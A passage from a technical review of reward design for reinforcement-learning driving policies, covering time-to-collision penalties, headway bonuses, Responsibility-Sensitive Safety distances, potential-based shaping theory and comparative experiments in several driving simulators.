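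On a motorway this hardly matters, but at traffic lights cars stop all the time. Kumar and colleagues represent a red light as a stationary vehicle of zero length at the stop line, so their policy constantly has to approach something that isn't moving. They replaced headway with a desired distance:

desired gap = 2 m + 1.5 s × speed

The desired gap is 2 metres at standstill and 24.5 metres at 15 m/s. The reward peaks at 1 when the actual gap equals it and falls off along a lognormal curve. With their constants, this simplifies to

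distance reward = exp(−½ × [ln(gap / desired gap)]²)

A car earns 0.79 at either half or double the desired gap. At 15 m/s, a car following at 4.9 metres, a fifth of the desired gap, still earns 0.27. The term solves the problem at standstill, but it rewards tailgating and, like headway, omits closing speed.

Kumar and colleagues use the TTC penalty to address closing speed and a rule outside the reward to address close following. If the gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance, the controller brakes at its maximum of 4 m/s² whatever the policy chooses. When both vehicles travel at 15 m/s, the rule applies at gaps below 22.5 metres. The trained policies kept shorter distances than human drivers, with less jerk, and got through a set of dangerous test scenarios. Because the rule is part of the controller, it is unclear from these results whether the reward alone would prevent close following.

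### Two states under one reward

Combining TTC and headway does not always remove the problem. The following example applies the car-following reward of Zhu and colleagues to two moments. In both, the ego vehicle drives at a steady 30 m/s, so the jerk term is zero. The leader is five metres long, and the headway includes that length.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 5 m | 32.8 m |
| Leader's speed | 30 m/s | 19.1 m/s |
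| TTC | infinite | 3 s |
| Headway | 0.33 s | 1.26 s |
| TTC term | 0 | −0.85 |
| Headway term | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Reward for the step | 0.01 | −0.19 |

State A gets the higher reward. Measuring headway from the gap alone changes the rewards to 0.00 and −0.22 but not their order.

If the leader holds its speed, the ego vehicle can avoid a crash in state B by braking at 1.8 m/s², and in state A it doesn't need to brake at all. But suppose that in state A the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle does the same one second later. During that second, the gap shrinks from 5 metres to 2 and the closing speed grows to 6 m/s. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 6 m/s and they collide a third of a second later. To prevent this, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 15 m/s², about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity.

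A faster reaction makes state A much less dangerous. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a driver model, tied to a United Nations regulation on automated vehicles, that brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. With those values the cars still collide, but at a closing speed of only 2.1 m/s, and braking at 6.5 m/s² would prevent the collision. The policy of Zhu and colleagues would hit the leader even if it reacted instantly, because its braking is limited to 3 m/s².

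The example compares single time steps, but training maximises the return over a whole drive. A policy in state A can raise its reward to 0.66 per step by dropping back to 32.8 metres and matching the leader's speed. A policy in state B can brake and leave the penalised region within seconds. The reward therefore does not make tailgating the best way to drive, and the policy that Zhu and colleagues trained kept headways between one and two seconds. The incentive to leave state A comes from the headway term alone, so it would be missing from a reward with a TTC term but no headway or distance term.

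### A safe distance that allows for hard braking

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) assumes that the car ahead may brake hard at any moment. The paper, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for driving with reasonable care, including one that sets the minimum gap behind another car.

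Let the leader travel at speed u and brake at up to b_lead. The ego vehicle travels at speed v. For a response time τ it may still accelerate at up to a, and after that it brakes at b_ego or harder until it stops. The distances are

leader's stopping distance = u² / 2b_lead

ego vehicle's distance during the response time = vτ + ½aτ²

ego vehicle's braking distance = (v + aτ)² / 2b_ego

The cars stay apart if the gap plus the leader's stopping distance exceeds the total distance the ego vehicle covers. Rearranging gives the minimum gap, which is zero if the result is negative:

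safe distance = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b_ego − u² / 2b_lead

The proof compares only the starting and final positions. This is enough if the leader can brake harder than the ego vehicle, because once their speeds are equal, the leader is slower for the rest of the stop and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

If the follower does not accelerate during the response time and both vehicles brake equally hard, the formula reduces to the one used for the safe-distance margin in the lorry example. With τ = 1 s and braking at 6 m/s², the required gap is 30 + 75 − 75 = 30 metres in state A and 30 + 75 − 30.4 = 74.6 metres in state B. Both states are unsafe. State A falls 25 metres short of the required gap, although its TTC penalty was zero. Unlike headway, the formula also accounts for the leader's speed and remains defined at standstill.

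It does not determine which state is worse, however. State B falls short by 41.8 metres, so a penalty proportional to the missing metres would still penalise state B more. A penalty based on the fraction of the safe distance would reverse the order, because state A has 17% of what it needs and state B has 44%. If the leader does brake at 6 m/s², state B also ends in a crash, at a closing speed of almost 17 m/s compared with 6 m/s in state A. State B is safer only if such braking is rare and the ego vehicle slows down promptly. The rule proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues requires the car to brake in every unsafe state, so they do not need to rank these states, but a designer who turns the distance into a reward term does.

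The required gap also depends strongly on the assumptions about reaction and braking, as the table shows for the same two states.

| Assumptions | Required in A | Required in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s response, both brake at 6 m/s² | 30 m | 74.6 m |
| 0.35 s response, both brake at 6 m/s² | 10.5 m | 55.1 m |
| As in the first row, but the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² while responding | 41.3 m | 85.9 m |
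| As in the first row, but the leader brakes at 8 m/s² | 48.8 m | 82.2 m |
| As in the first row, but the leader can stop instantly | 105 m | 105 m |

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to verify that cars following the RSS rules for a single lane do not collide. The guarantee holds only within the chosen limits, including how hard the car ahead can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the following car cannot know this limit. If the assumed value is too low, the guarantee does not cover a leader that brakes harder. With an extremely high value, the following car must treat every leader as a stationary obstacle, which makes traffic very slow. They propose that regulators set the values.

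Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a further problem when the ego vehicle has better brakes than the leader, a case the original proof does not cover. If the leader in state A brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes at 9 m/s² one second later, the formula gives a required gap of 30 + 50 − 75 = 5 metres, exactly the gap available. But the ego vehicle gains 3 metres on the leader during the response time and another 6 metres before it slows to the leader's speed, so it needs a gap of 9 metres. The cars would collide partway through the stop, even though their calculated resting places do not overlap. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected formula that also checks the moment when the two speeds are equal.

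Available braking also changes with the road surface, slope, curves, tyres and the condition of the brakes. If a slippery road limits both cars to 3 m/s², state A still requires 30 metres, because the two braking distances cancel at equal speeds, but state B requires 119 metres instead of 74.6. A reward term with constants for dry asphalt would therefore understate the danger most when the road is slippery and the ego vehicle is closing fast.

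## Does adding the term change which driving policy is best?

A designer usually adds a TTC penalty to help a policy learn to avoid crashes, not to change which policy is best. But training maximises the total reward, and the policy that maximises the total may not maximise the true reward. Potential-based shaping prevents this, but ordinary TTC penalties and headway bonuses can sometimes give a policy more reward for crashing or dawdling than for driving well.

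### Paying only for changes

The guarantee comes from a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. Klassen's lecture slides on their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so riding back and forth earns a point per round trip. Without discounting, the best policy is to do this forever. Randløv and Alstrøm met the same problem in a more complicated bicycle task. They rewarded riding towards the goal without penalising riding away from it, and the learned policy was to ride in circles around the start, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

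The remedy is to take back for a step away whatever the step forward earned. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

shaping reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ignoring discounting, if Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, shaping adds 3 points for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back. A step forward and back therefore loses 2 points in total, as it did before shaping.

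Over a whole drive, almost everything cancels. For three steps, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. After N steps, this leaves

shaped return = true return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The first state does not depend on the policy, so the last term shifts every policy's return by the same amount. If the drive never ends and Φ is bounded, the middle term shrinks to zero and the ranking of policies does not change.

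Klassen's slides give a state-by-state proof. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and driving optimally afterwards. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so the best action stays the same. Every policy's return from s shifts by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

When a drive does end, the middle term matters because the policy influences where it ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the state with the lower true reward is worth more whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Setting Φ to zero wherever a drive stops, including when time runs out,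 removes the problem. That last case is easy to overlook in a simulator with a fixed time limit.

### A near miss with a refund

The table shows how potential-based shaping affects a TTC term as a car closes in on a slower one, brakes, and falls back to where it started. The potential Φ is the logarithm from the car-following reward, ln(TTC/7), when TTC is below 7 seconds, and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, the discount factor is 1.

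| TTC | Ordinary penalty | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 0 | – |
| 5 s | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| 3 s | −0.85 | −0.51 |
| 2 s | −1.25 | −0.41 |
| 3 s | −0.85 | +0.41 |
| 5 s | −0.34 | +0.51 |
| 8 s | 0 | +0.34 |
| Total | about −3.6 | 0 |

The ordinary penalty applies at every moment of low TTC. The potential-based version subtracts reward during the approach and adds it back during the retreat, so it doesn't penalize total exposure to low TTC. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast between direct shaping, which rewards the value of Φ at each step, and potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in Φ. If the car stayed at a TTC of 2 seconds for ten more steps, the ordinary penalty would grow by 12.5 points, while the potential-based total would still be zero.

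The table also shows that the ordinary penalty is not potential-based, because without discounting a potential-based term must sum to zero over a loop, and the penalty does not. The penalty is not potential-based with discounting either. Suppose a designer wants to subtract 0.2 points for each step in some dangerous state, with γ = 0.99. A potential-based term can do this only if Φ is 20 in that state, because (0.99 − 1) × 20 = −0.2. But the term would then add 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 points when the car entered that state from one with a potential of zero, and no TTC penalty rewards a car for entering a dangerous state.

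*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) restates the converse of the theorem. Without assumptions about the task, an added term is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it is equivalent to potential-based shaping. A TTC penalty may change the best policy on one road and not on another, so the designer can't assume either outcome in general.

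A potential-based TTC term rewards the car at the moment it crashes. At a TTC of 0.1 seconds the potential is −4.25, and a crash ends the drive, so the potential after it must be zero. The final step therefore adds 4.25 points, which cancels everything the car lost on the approach. This is correct, because under the theorem the true reward alone must deter crashes, so it needs an adequate collision penalty. The car-following reward has none, so if its TTC penalty were converted to a potential, only the loss of later headway bonuses would discourage a crash.

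Discounting causes a smaller problem. Müller and Kudenko point out that when potentials are negative, a slight worsening can earn a positive shaping reward. With γ = 0.99, a car at a TTC of 2 seconds earns about 0.013 points for staying there, and still earns something if its TTC falls to 1.98 seconds in one step. These rewards do not change the ranking of policies, because they offset the discounting of the later reward for raising TTC again and leave the discounted total the same. They can still mislead a policy early in training, before it has learned what comes next.

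Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q estimates include the potential Φ. A TTC potential is in effect a first guess about which traffic situations are good, and experience gradually overrides it.

The theorem concerns which policy is best. It does not guarantee that a limited amount of training will find that policy, even when the potential equals the true optimal values. Müller and Kudenko tested such a potential in a simple 25-by-25 grid. Learning converged quickly when the other initial estimates were zero, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1.

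### When enduring danger costs more than crashing

In the *SceneFactory* reward of Zhu and colleagues, a collision subtracts 6 points, as much as one second spent at a TTC of half a second or less. The table shows how long a vehicle must spend at longer TTCs to lose the same 6 points, at 30 steps per second.

| Steady TTC | Penalty per step | Time to reach 6 points, no discounting | Time to reach 6 points, γ = 0.99 |
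|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s or less | 0.20 | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| 1 s | 0.10 | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 2 s | 0.05 | 4.0 s | never (at most 5 points) |

If a car is expected to spend more than three seconds at a TTC of 1 second, crashing immediately gives it a better score on these two terms alone. Such long exposure is unusual behind a single vehicle, because the car would have to keep closing in to hold TTC at 1 second, and a ten-metre gap would shrink to half a metre in three seconds. It is more plausible in dense traffic, because the penalty uses the lowest TTC to any neighbour, and one close encounter can follow another.

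The rest of the reward mostly removes the incentive to crash. Progress earns 2 points per metre, so at a TTC of 1 second any car moving faster than 1.5 m/s gains more from progress than it loses to the penalty. The 45-point reward for reaching the goal helps less, because at γ = 0.99 it is worth only about 2 points when the goal is ten seconds away. Crashing could therefore increase the total reward only for a car that is nearly stuck, far from its goal and under continuing threat of collision. The trained policy collided in 4.6% of test drives, which gives no sign that it had learned to cause collisions. However, lowering the progress reward to encourage caution would also make crashing relatively more attractive.

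The documentation of highway-env, a driving simulator from the Farama Foundation, forbids negative rewards because a policy that expects only losses may prefer to end the drive early by colliding. Rewards are instead scaled to between 0 and 1, with the justification that adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy. This is false when drives can end early, and if it were true, negative rewards would do no harm. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant c to the reward at every step amounts to shaping with a constant potential, c/(γ − 1), in every state. Shaping is only sure to preserve the best policy if the potential is zero where a drive ends, and this potential is not. Adding a positive constant therefore favours long drives, and adding a negative one favours short drives.

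### When following pays more than arriving

A headway bonus is a positive reward per step, so it can favour drives that take longer. Suppose a designer takes the bonus, which peaks at about 0.65 per step, from the car-following reward and adds it to a reward of 1 point per metre of progress. The car can now also change lanes, acts ten times a second and has one kilometre to go. It can follow a lorry at 20 m/s, or overtake and drive at 25 m/s on an empty lane, where it has no leader and earns no headway bonus.

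| | Follow the lorry | Overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 1 km | 50 s | 40 s |
| Progress | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Headway bonus | 325 | 0 |
| Total | 1,325 | 1,000 |

Following scores 325 points more than overtaking, although it takes ten seconds longer and overtaking leaves the car with no vehicle ahead. A slower lorry would increase this advantage, with the bonus reaching 650 points at 10 m/s. Discounting reduces the advantage but does not remove it in the 20 m/s case, because the following car is ahead from the start, earning 2.0 + 0.65 = 2.65 points per step while the overtaking car earns 2.5.

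The original car-following policy cannot overtake, so the problem does not arise there, but it would if a designer copied the bonus into a lane-changing task. Turning the bonus into a potential would remove the problem, because the car would gain reward for reaching a good headway, lose it on leaving, and earn nothing extra for staying.

*SceneFactory* has a similar bonus for lane-keeping rather than headway. A car earns up to 0.08 points per step for staying in its lane, or 2.4 points per second. Without discounting, a car that took 49 seconds to reach its goal could earn about 70 more points than one that took 20, since both would receive the same 45 points for arriving. With the discount factor that Zhu and colleagues use in training, all future lane-keeping is worth at most 8 points, and a 29-second delay makes the goal almost worthless, so it is better to arrive promptly. Designers often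 choose the discount factor to make training stable, but here it is also the only thing that prevents the best policy from being to drive slowly.

### What designers report

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. They judged that 13 clearly used reward shaping and another two arguably did. The shaping encouraged behaviour such as staying near the lane centre, keeping away from other vehicles and not changing lanes. Most of the publications did not discuss shaping, so the classification involves judgement.

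Knox and colleagues studied the rewards in eight of the 13 papers in detail, mostly with help from the rewards' designers. None of the eight papers explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether shaping left the best policy unchanged. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of these discussed a drawback, which was that its racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track and so could not take the fastest lines. Without a separate true reward, a reader cannot tell whether a policy drives badly because it was poorly trained or because the reward favours bad driving.

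Knox and colleagues also compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. People would presumably prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crashing car a higher return. Under all nine, driving would earn a higher return than staying parked even with more crashes per kilometre than the team's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. These calculations leave out discounting, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

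The same comparison can be made for *SceneFactory*, which appeared five years later. On a 100-metre route, a car that drives at 10 m/s into a stationary vehicle halfway along earns 100 points for progress. It loses 6 for the collision and about 10 in TTC penalties on the approach, leaving about 84. A car that stays parked in its lane for the full 50 seconds earns at most 45, its lane-keeping reward minus a penalty for idling. The car that crashes scores higher, with or without discounting. The TTC penalty lowers that car's score, but by far too little to correct the ranking.

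Such lenient collision penalties are practical because, under a heavy penalty, a policy that still drives badly may learn that staying still is safest and then stop improving. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but argue that better starting policies or explicit, careful reward shaping can address it. They think the true reward should not depend on how well the current policy drives.

### Is a near miss itself a harm?

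The case against ordinary TTC penalties assumes that low TTC matters only as a sign of crash risk. One can argue that a near miss is also bad because it frightens people, even if nobody gets hurt. On this view, a TTC penalty belongs in the true reward. Cancelling it with a later reward when the car slows down would then be a mistake, because slowing down does not undo the passenger's fright.

Knox and colleagues provide some support for this. They say a true reward should measure, among other things, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car, including pedestrians and cyclists. Their example is a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. For a moment, the passenger doesn't know whether the driver has seen the hazard, which is unpleasant even if the situation turns out to have been safe. They describe this as a common experience but don't measure it,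 and they don't propose using TTC to capture it.

If one accepts the reply, it no longer matters that the penalty changes the best policy, because a policy that frightens people less really is better. But accepting it also places demands on the penalty that published TTC terms do not meet:

- It has to follow fear, and TTC does so only loosely. Tailgating at equal speed may frighten the people in both cars, but a TTC term does not register it.
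- It has to count everyone's fear. A term based on the ego vehicle's own conflicts ahead leaves out a driver behind who has to brake hard.
- Its weight has to express how bad the fright is compared with a crash. Equating one second of very low TTC with a collision, as *SceneFactory* does, is hard to defend as a judgement about harm.
- It must not charge for crash risk again. Knox and colleagues warn against two terms that measure the same outcome, and the collision penalty already covers crashes.

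The reply also restricts how a designer may set the weight. Knox and colleagues accept adjusting a shaping term until training works well, because shaping is part of the solution method. But a term in the true reward defines the problem, so they think a designer should change it only after learning something about what people value. Knox and colleagues found that all eight research groups that described their design process to them had tuned their rewards by trial and error. They suggest pricing every outcome at what people would pay to avoid it as a possible alternative. American transport officials already do this for deaths, and valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, but the paper gives no corresponding figure for a near miss.

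The reply therefore justifies some lasting penalty for frightening people, but not the particular penalties in use. A designer who holds both views can combine a modest ordinary penalty for fright, based on whichever measure tracks it best, with a TTC potential to speed up learning about crashes.

### Several cars learning at once

The theorem concerns a single learner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* reports that most studies train only the ego vehicle and treat other road users as part of the environment, so the theorem applies to those studies. When several cars learn together, each car's best policy depends on what the others do, and there may be no single best policy to preserve. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no car can gain by changing only its own.

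Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. The argument uses the same cancelling sum to show that, if the other policies stay fixed, shaping shifts all of one learner's returns equally. But shaping can change which equilibrium the learners reach, because it changes what they try early on.

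Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small game for two learners. The first learner can choose a safe route worth 9 points or a risky one. On the risky route, both receive 10 points if their next actions match and lose 10 if they differ. Without shaping, the learners settled on the 10-point outcome in 72% of 100 runs. A helpful potential raised this to 100%, and a misleading one that favoured the −10 outcome lowered it to 0%. With the misleading potential, the learners took the safe route because the −10 outcome is not an equilibrium. They settled on the −10 outcome when Devlin and Kudenko rewarded it directly, without the potential-based form.

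A merge offers a similar choice. Either car can go first while the other yields, and both arrangements may be equilibria. By the theorem, a TTC potential cannot make a collision an equilibrium if it was not one before. It can affect which car learns to yield, and one arrangement may be worse for traffic than the other. This is an inference from the theorem and the game, which is far simpler than a motorway.

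The rule that the potential must be zero at final states also applies here. Grześ shows that if the game ends at the −10 outcome and a large potential remains there, that outcome becomes a new equilibrium. Similarly, in a simulator that ends merging scenes after a fixed time, a nonzero TTC potential at the last step could create a new equilibrium.

The potential may also change during training. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that both guarantees still hold if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the learner visited it. A TTC potential could therefore have a threshold that adapts to traffic, as the penalty in SAINT-ACC does, without changing the best policy of a single car or the equilibria of several. But a TTC potential cannot correct a poor true reward. If the true reward gives no weight to crashes among other vehicles,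 adding the potential will not change the best policy to account for them.

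## What happens to collisions, speed and following gaps when the term is added?

Adding a surrogate term reduced collisions in two experiments with the CARLA simulator, and speed changed little in one of them. In a third experiment, with the SMARTS simulator, such terms sped up early learning but led to worse driving in the end. Few other researchers have trained the same policy with and without the term, so most of the direct evidence comes from these three experiments.

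### A graded risk term at junctions

*Balancing Progress and Safety* trains policies to cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, using a camera and a laser scanner. Its risk term rises gradually with danger. For a vehicle ahead, it takes the desired clearance from the worst-case braking rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and compares the actual gap with it. Leaving out sideways distance, the penalty is

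penalty = 1 / [1 + (gap / desired clearance)⁴]⁴

When both cars are travelling at 4 m/s, the desired clearance to the car ahead is about 4.7 metres. The penalty is 0.06 at that gap, 0.78 at half of it and 1 at contact. A similar penalty uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. For crossing vehicles, the term replaces the RSS part with a logarithm of TTC that starts at 7 seconds, with TTC calculated as if both vehicles were accelerating towards each other. The term includes only the most dangerous neighbouring vehicle.

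The table compares the full reward with the same reward without the risk term. Both versions reward progress, lane keeping, steady speed and comfort, and penalise collisions and leaving the road. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Risk term | Success | Collision | Left the road | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Without | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 3.26 m/s |
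| 0.5 | With | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 3.47 m/s |
| 0.75 | Without | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 3.13 m/s |
| 0.75 | With | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 3.11 m/s |
| 1.0 | Without | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 2.91 m/s |
| 1.0 | With | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 2.78 m/s |

Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, and the cars did not achieve this by driving very slowly. But they left the road far more often. The increase in exits offset 38% to 54% of the reduction in collisions, depending on traffic density, so completed drives rose by only 9 to 15 percentage points.

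The paper calls the exits a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. Judging by the reward weights, the car probably leaves the road because it sometimes swerves too far away from other cars, though no experiment in the paper tests this. The risk term can subtract up to 1 point per step, and the car can often reduce that penalty by moving sideways. Driving a full lane width off-centre subtracts only 0.125 points per step. The final penalty for leaving the road is 50 points, at least as much as for a collision, so the car does not get a smaller penalty by ending the drive that way.

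### Distance, TTC and a forecast in a roundabout

*Predictive Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Safety Potential* compares four rewards for a policy that controls the accelerator and brake in a CARLA roundabout. The first has no safety term, the second penalises short distances and the third penalises low TTC. The fourth uses Safety Potential, a short-range forecast of how much the paths of the ego vehicle and other vehicles will overlap, weighted by time.

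The paper gives the results for Safety Potential and its lead over the alternatives. The other rows of the table are calculated from these figures, and the last column is the remainder.

| Safety term | Success | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 21.75% | 0.25% |
| Distance | 81% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| TTC | 88.25% | 10.25% | 1.5% |
| Safety Potential | 94% | 3% | 3% |

The plain TTC term halved collisions and raised success by about 10 points. The forecast did better still, which is consistent with the paper's criticism of TTC and distance terms. Predictions that assume constant speed and heading are poor in a roundabout, where the ego vehicle has to react to cars on curved paths. Adding a rule that intervened during driving reduced collisions to below 1% without lowering success.

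### Penalising the road edge on an empty track

*Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a risk penalty without other traffic. The car drives around a track with obstacles in CarRacing, a simple two-dimensional simulator. The penalty applies near or beyond the edge of the road, so the result tells us about risk terms in general and not about TTC.

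They raised this penalty from 1 to 200 points and left the collision penalty at 600. They also raised the bonus for reaching new parts of the track from 1 to 1.4 points and lengthened training drives from 700 to 1,200 steps. The table gives totals over 1,000 test drives for three learning algorithms, before and after these changes.

| Algorithm | Times off the track | Times near the edge | Survival time |
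|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 → 0 | 47 → 42 | 1,628 → 1,693 s |
| DDPG | 771 → 769 | 3,172 → 3,156 | 1,278 → 1,328 s |
| PPO | 721 → 5 | 5,323 → 3,177 | 1,654 → 3,706 s |

The PPO policy improved greatly, although its average survival time was still under four seconds per drive. After the changes, the DQN policy had the best edge and exit counts because it chose "no action" at every step of the test. Wu and colleagues saw this in its action record and called the policy invalid. They also found that the PPO policy braked often and moved more slowly than the DDPG policy.

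Because three settings changed at once, the experiment cannot show how much of the PPO improvement came from the risk penalty. Using longer drives in training could have helped on its own, since Wu and colleagues argue that a policy trained on short drives cannot predict that the car will later run off the track. They report no collision counts, so it is unclear whether the car became better at avoiding obstacles.

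### Faster learning, worse final driving

The contrary finding comes from Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. They present COX-Q, a training method that keeps safety apart from the reward, as a cost with a limit. In simplified form, it maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − limit)

and raises the weight λ for as long as the cost exceeds the limit. The ego vehicle drives among reactive traffic in SMARTS, where it overtakes on a two-lane highway or turns left at a junction without lights. It earns 1 point per metre and 30 for reaching its goal. A collision, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side or leaving the route costs 10, and nothing else has a cost. With this plain cost, the COX-Q policies collided in 99 of 2,000 test drives when overtaking, 12 at a four-way intersection and 21 at a T-junction.

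Li and colleagues had also tried TTC and a risk field, which assigns a degree of danger to the space around vehicles, as costs. Both sped up learning at first, but the final performance was worse than with the plain cost. They report this as an observation and give no figures, so it is unclear how much worse the performance was, or whether the loss was in collisions, progress or both. Their main driving results come from one training run per method, so chance could also have contributed to the difference.

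They suggest that surrogate measures build in a bias about what danger looks like. A TTC cost focuses on particular kinds of potential collision and may keep the policy from exploring other ways to drive, whereas a cost for the bad outcome alone leaves it free to find better solutions. For example, a car turning left through oncoming traffic may have to pass through a moment of low TTC to use a safe gap, and a policy that avoids every such moment may never learn to judge the gap.

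The pattern may also arise because an ordinary TTC term can change which policy is best, as the shaping theorem implies, so continued training may bring the policy closer to the wrong goal. The TTC term would then cause both the early gain and the later loss. Repeating the trial with a potential-based TTC term would help distinguish between the explanations. If the final loss disappeared, the changed goal would be the likelier cause.

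### Why the experiments disagree

A plausible explanation is that the policies were at different stages of learning. Without a risk term, the policies in *Balancing Progress and Safety* crashed in 36% to 63% of drives, and those in the roundabout study in about 22%. The plain-cost policies of Li and colleagues crashed in 0.6% to 5%. A policy that crashes in a third of its drives can learn a lot from an early warning, while one that rarely crashes has less to gain but is still subject to any bias the warning introduces. All three groups may therefore be right, and the CARLA experiments may have captured the early benefit that Li and colleagues also saw. The simulators, sensors and tasks differ too much to confirm this by comparing crash rates.

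Experiments by Jaeger and colleagues suggest the same. Their simple reward did worse than a denser one with a small mini-batch and better with a larger one. With 30 times as many samples and a still larger mini-batch, the simple reward's driving score rose from 31 to 64 out of 100. They suspect that large batches reduce the randomness that helps a policy escape mediocre solutions, so a policy is more likely to get stuck when a dense reward creates many of them. But their simple reward still penalises TTC violations, and the dense reward consists largely of terms for speed and position, so the result is about detailed guidance in general.

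In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, the risk term prevented more collisions in dense traffic, but the relative reduction shrank from 45% at the lowest density to 38% at the highest. The behaviour of other cars may matter more than traffic density. In the overtaking task in SMARTS, other cars change lanes instantaneously and without signalling, so TTC can drop from infinity to a dangerous value in one step, too late to serve as a warning.

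The weight of the term may matter too, especially in constrained training. Li and colleagues set the cost limit at 0.01, which is practically zero. If they kept that limit when they added TTC, every brief low value would have counted as a violation, and λ would have kept rising until the policy avoided such moments almost regardless of how much reward it lost. The weight of a fixed penalty does not increase during training. Li and colleagues do not describe the settings of the discarded trials, so this explanation is a guess.

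Jaeger and colleagues also suggest that the learning algorithm could matter. PPO learns from rewards summed over many steps, while methods based on Q-learning rely on step-by-step predictions and may learn less well from a sparse reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* fits this idea, since its DQN policies benefited from the risk term. However, COX-Q also learns from step-by-step predictions, and it did best with the sparse cost.

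To settle the matter, a team would have to train policies with and without the term in the same simulator, using several weights and random seeds, and plot collisions against training time. If the curves crossed, the term would be useful early in training and harmful later.

### Slow driving, early stops and wide gaps

A danger penalty is zero when the ego vehicle is parked on an empty road, so designers worry that it will make a policy timid. There is little measured evidence that it does. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, the risk term raised average speed by 6% in the lightest traffic and lowered it by 4% in the densest, and no drive with the term ran out of time. Wu and colleagues trained a DQN policy that stayed motionless, which is a clear failure, but they also changed other parts of the reward.

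*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* cautions that combining shaped rewards with safety rewards may leave a policy trailing other vehicles at low speed. A headway bonus could cause this, because it can make following a lorry earn more reward than overtaking it. None of the experiments above measures how long a policy stays behind a slow vehicle that it could safely pass.

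Early stopping did occur during the development of *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, which trains a car for city streets in the traffic simulator SUMO. An early reward penalised the car if it failed to brake within a set distance of a red light or an occupied pedestrian crossing, and the car stopped too soon. When the team shortened the distance, the car evaded the penalty and learned to break the rules. The team fixed this by placing an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line, as Kumar and colleagues do. The paper gives no figures for the failed versions.

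The distance term in the roundabout study may have had a similar effect. Compared with no safety term, it reduced collisions by 9.25 points but raised success by only 3, so the share of drives that neither succeeded nor crashed rose by 6.25 points. Waiting too long to enter the roundabout would produce this pattern, but so would other failures, such as taking a wrong exit.

Wide gaps appear in the SUMO results. That system has a fast and a comfortable driving mode, with these averages over 25 test drives each:

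| | Fast | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of TTC term | 2 | 2 |
| Weight of headway bonus | 3 | 1.5 |
| Headway | 3.0 s | 6.4 s |
| TTC | 5.6 s | 5.5 s |
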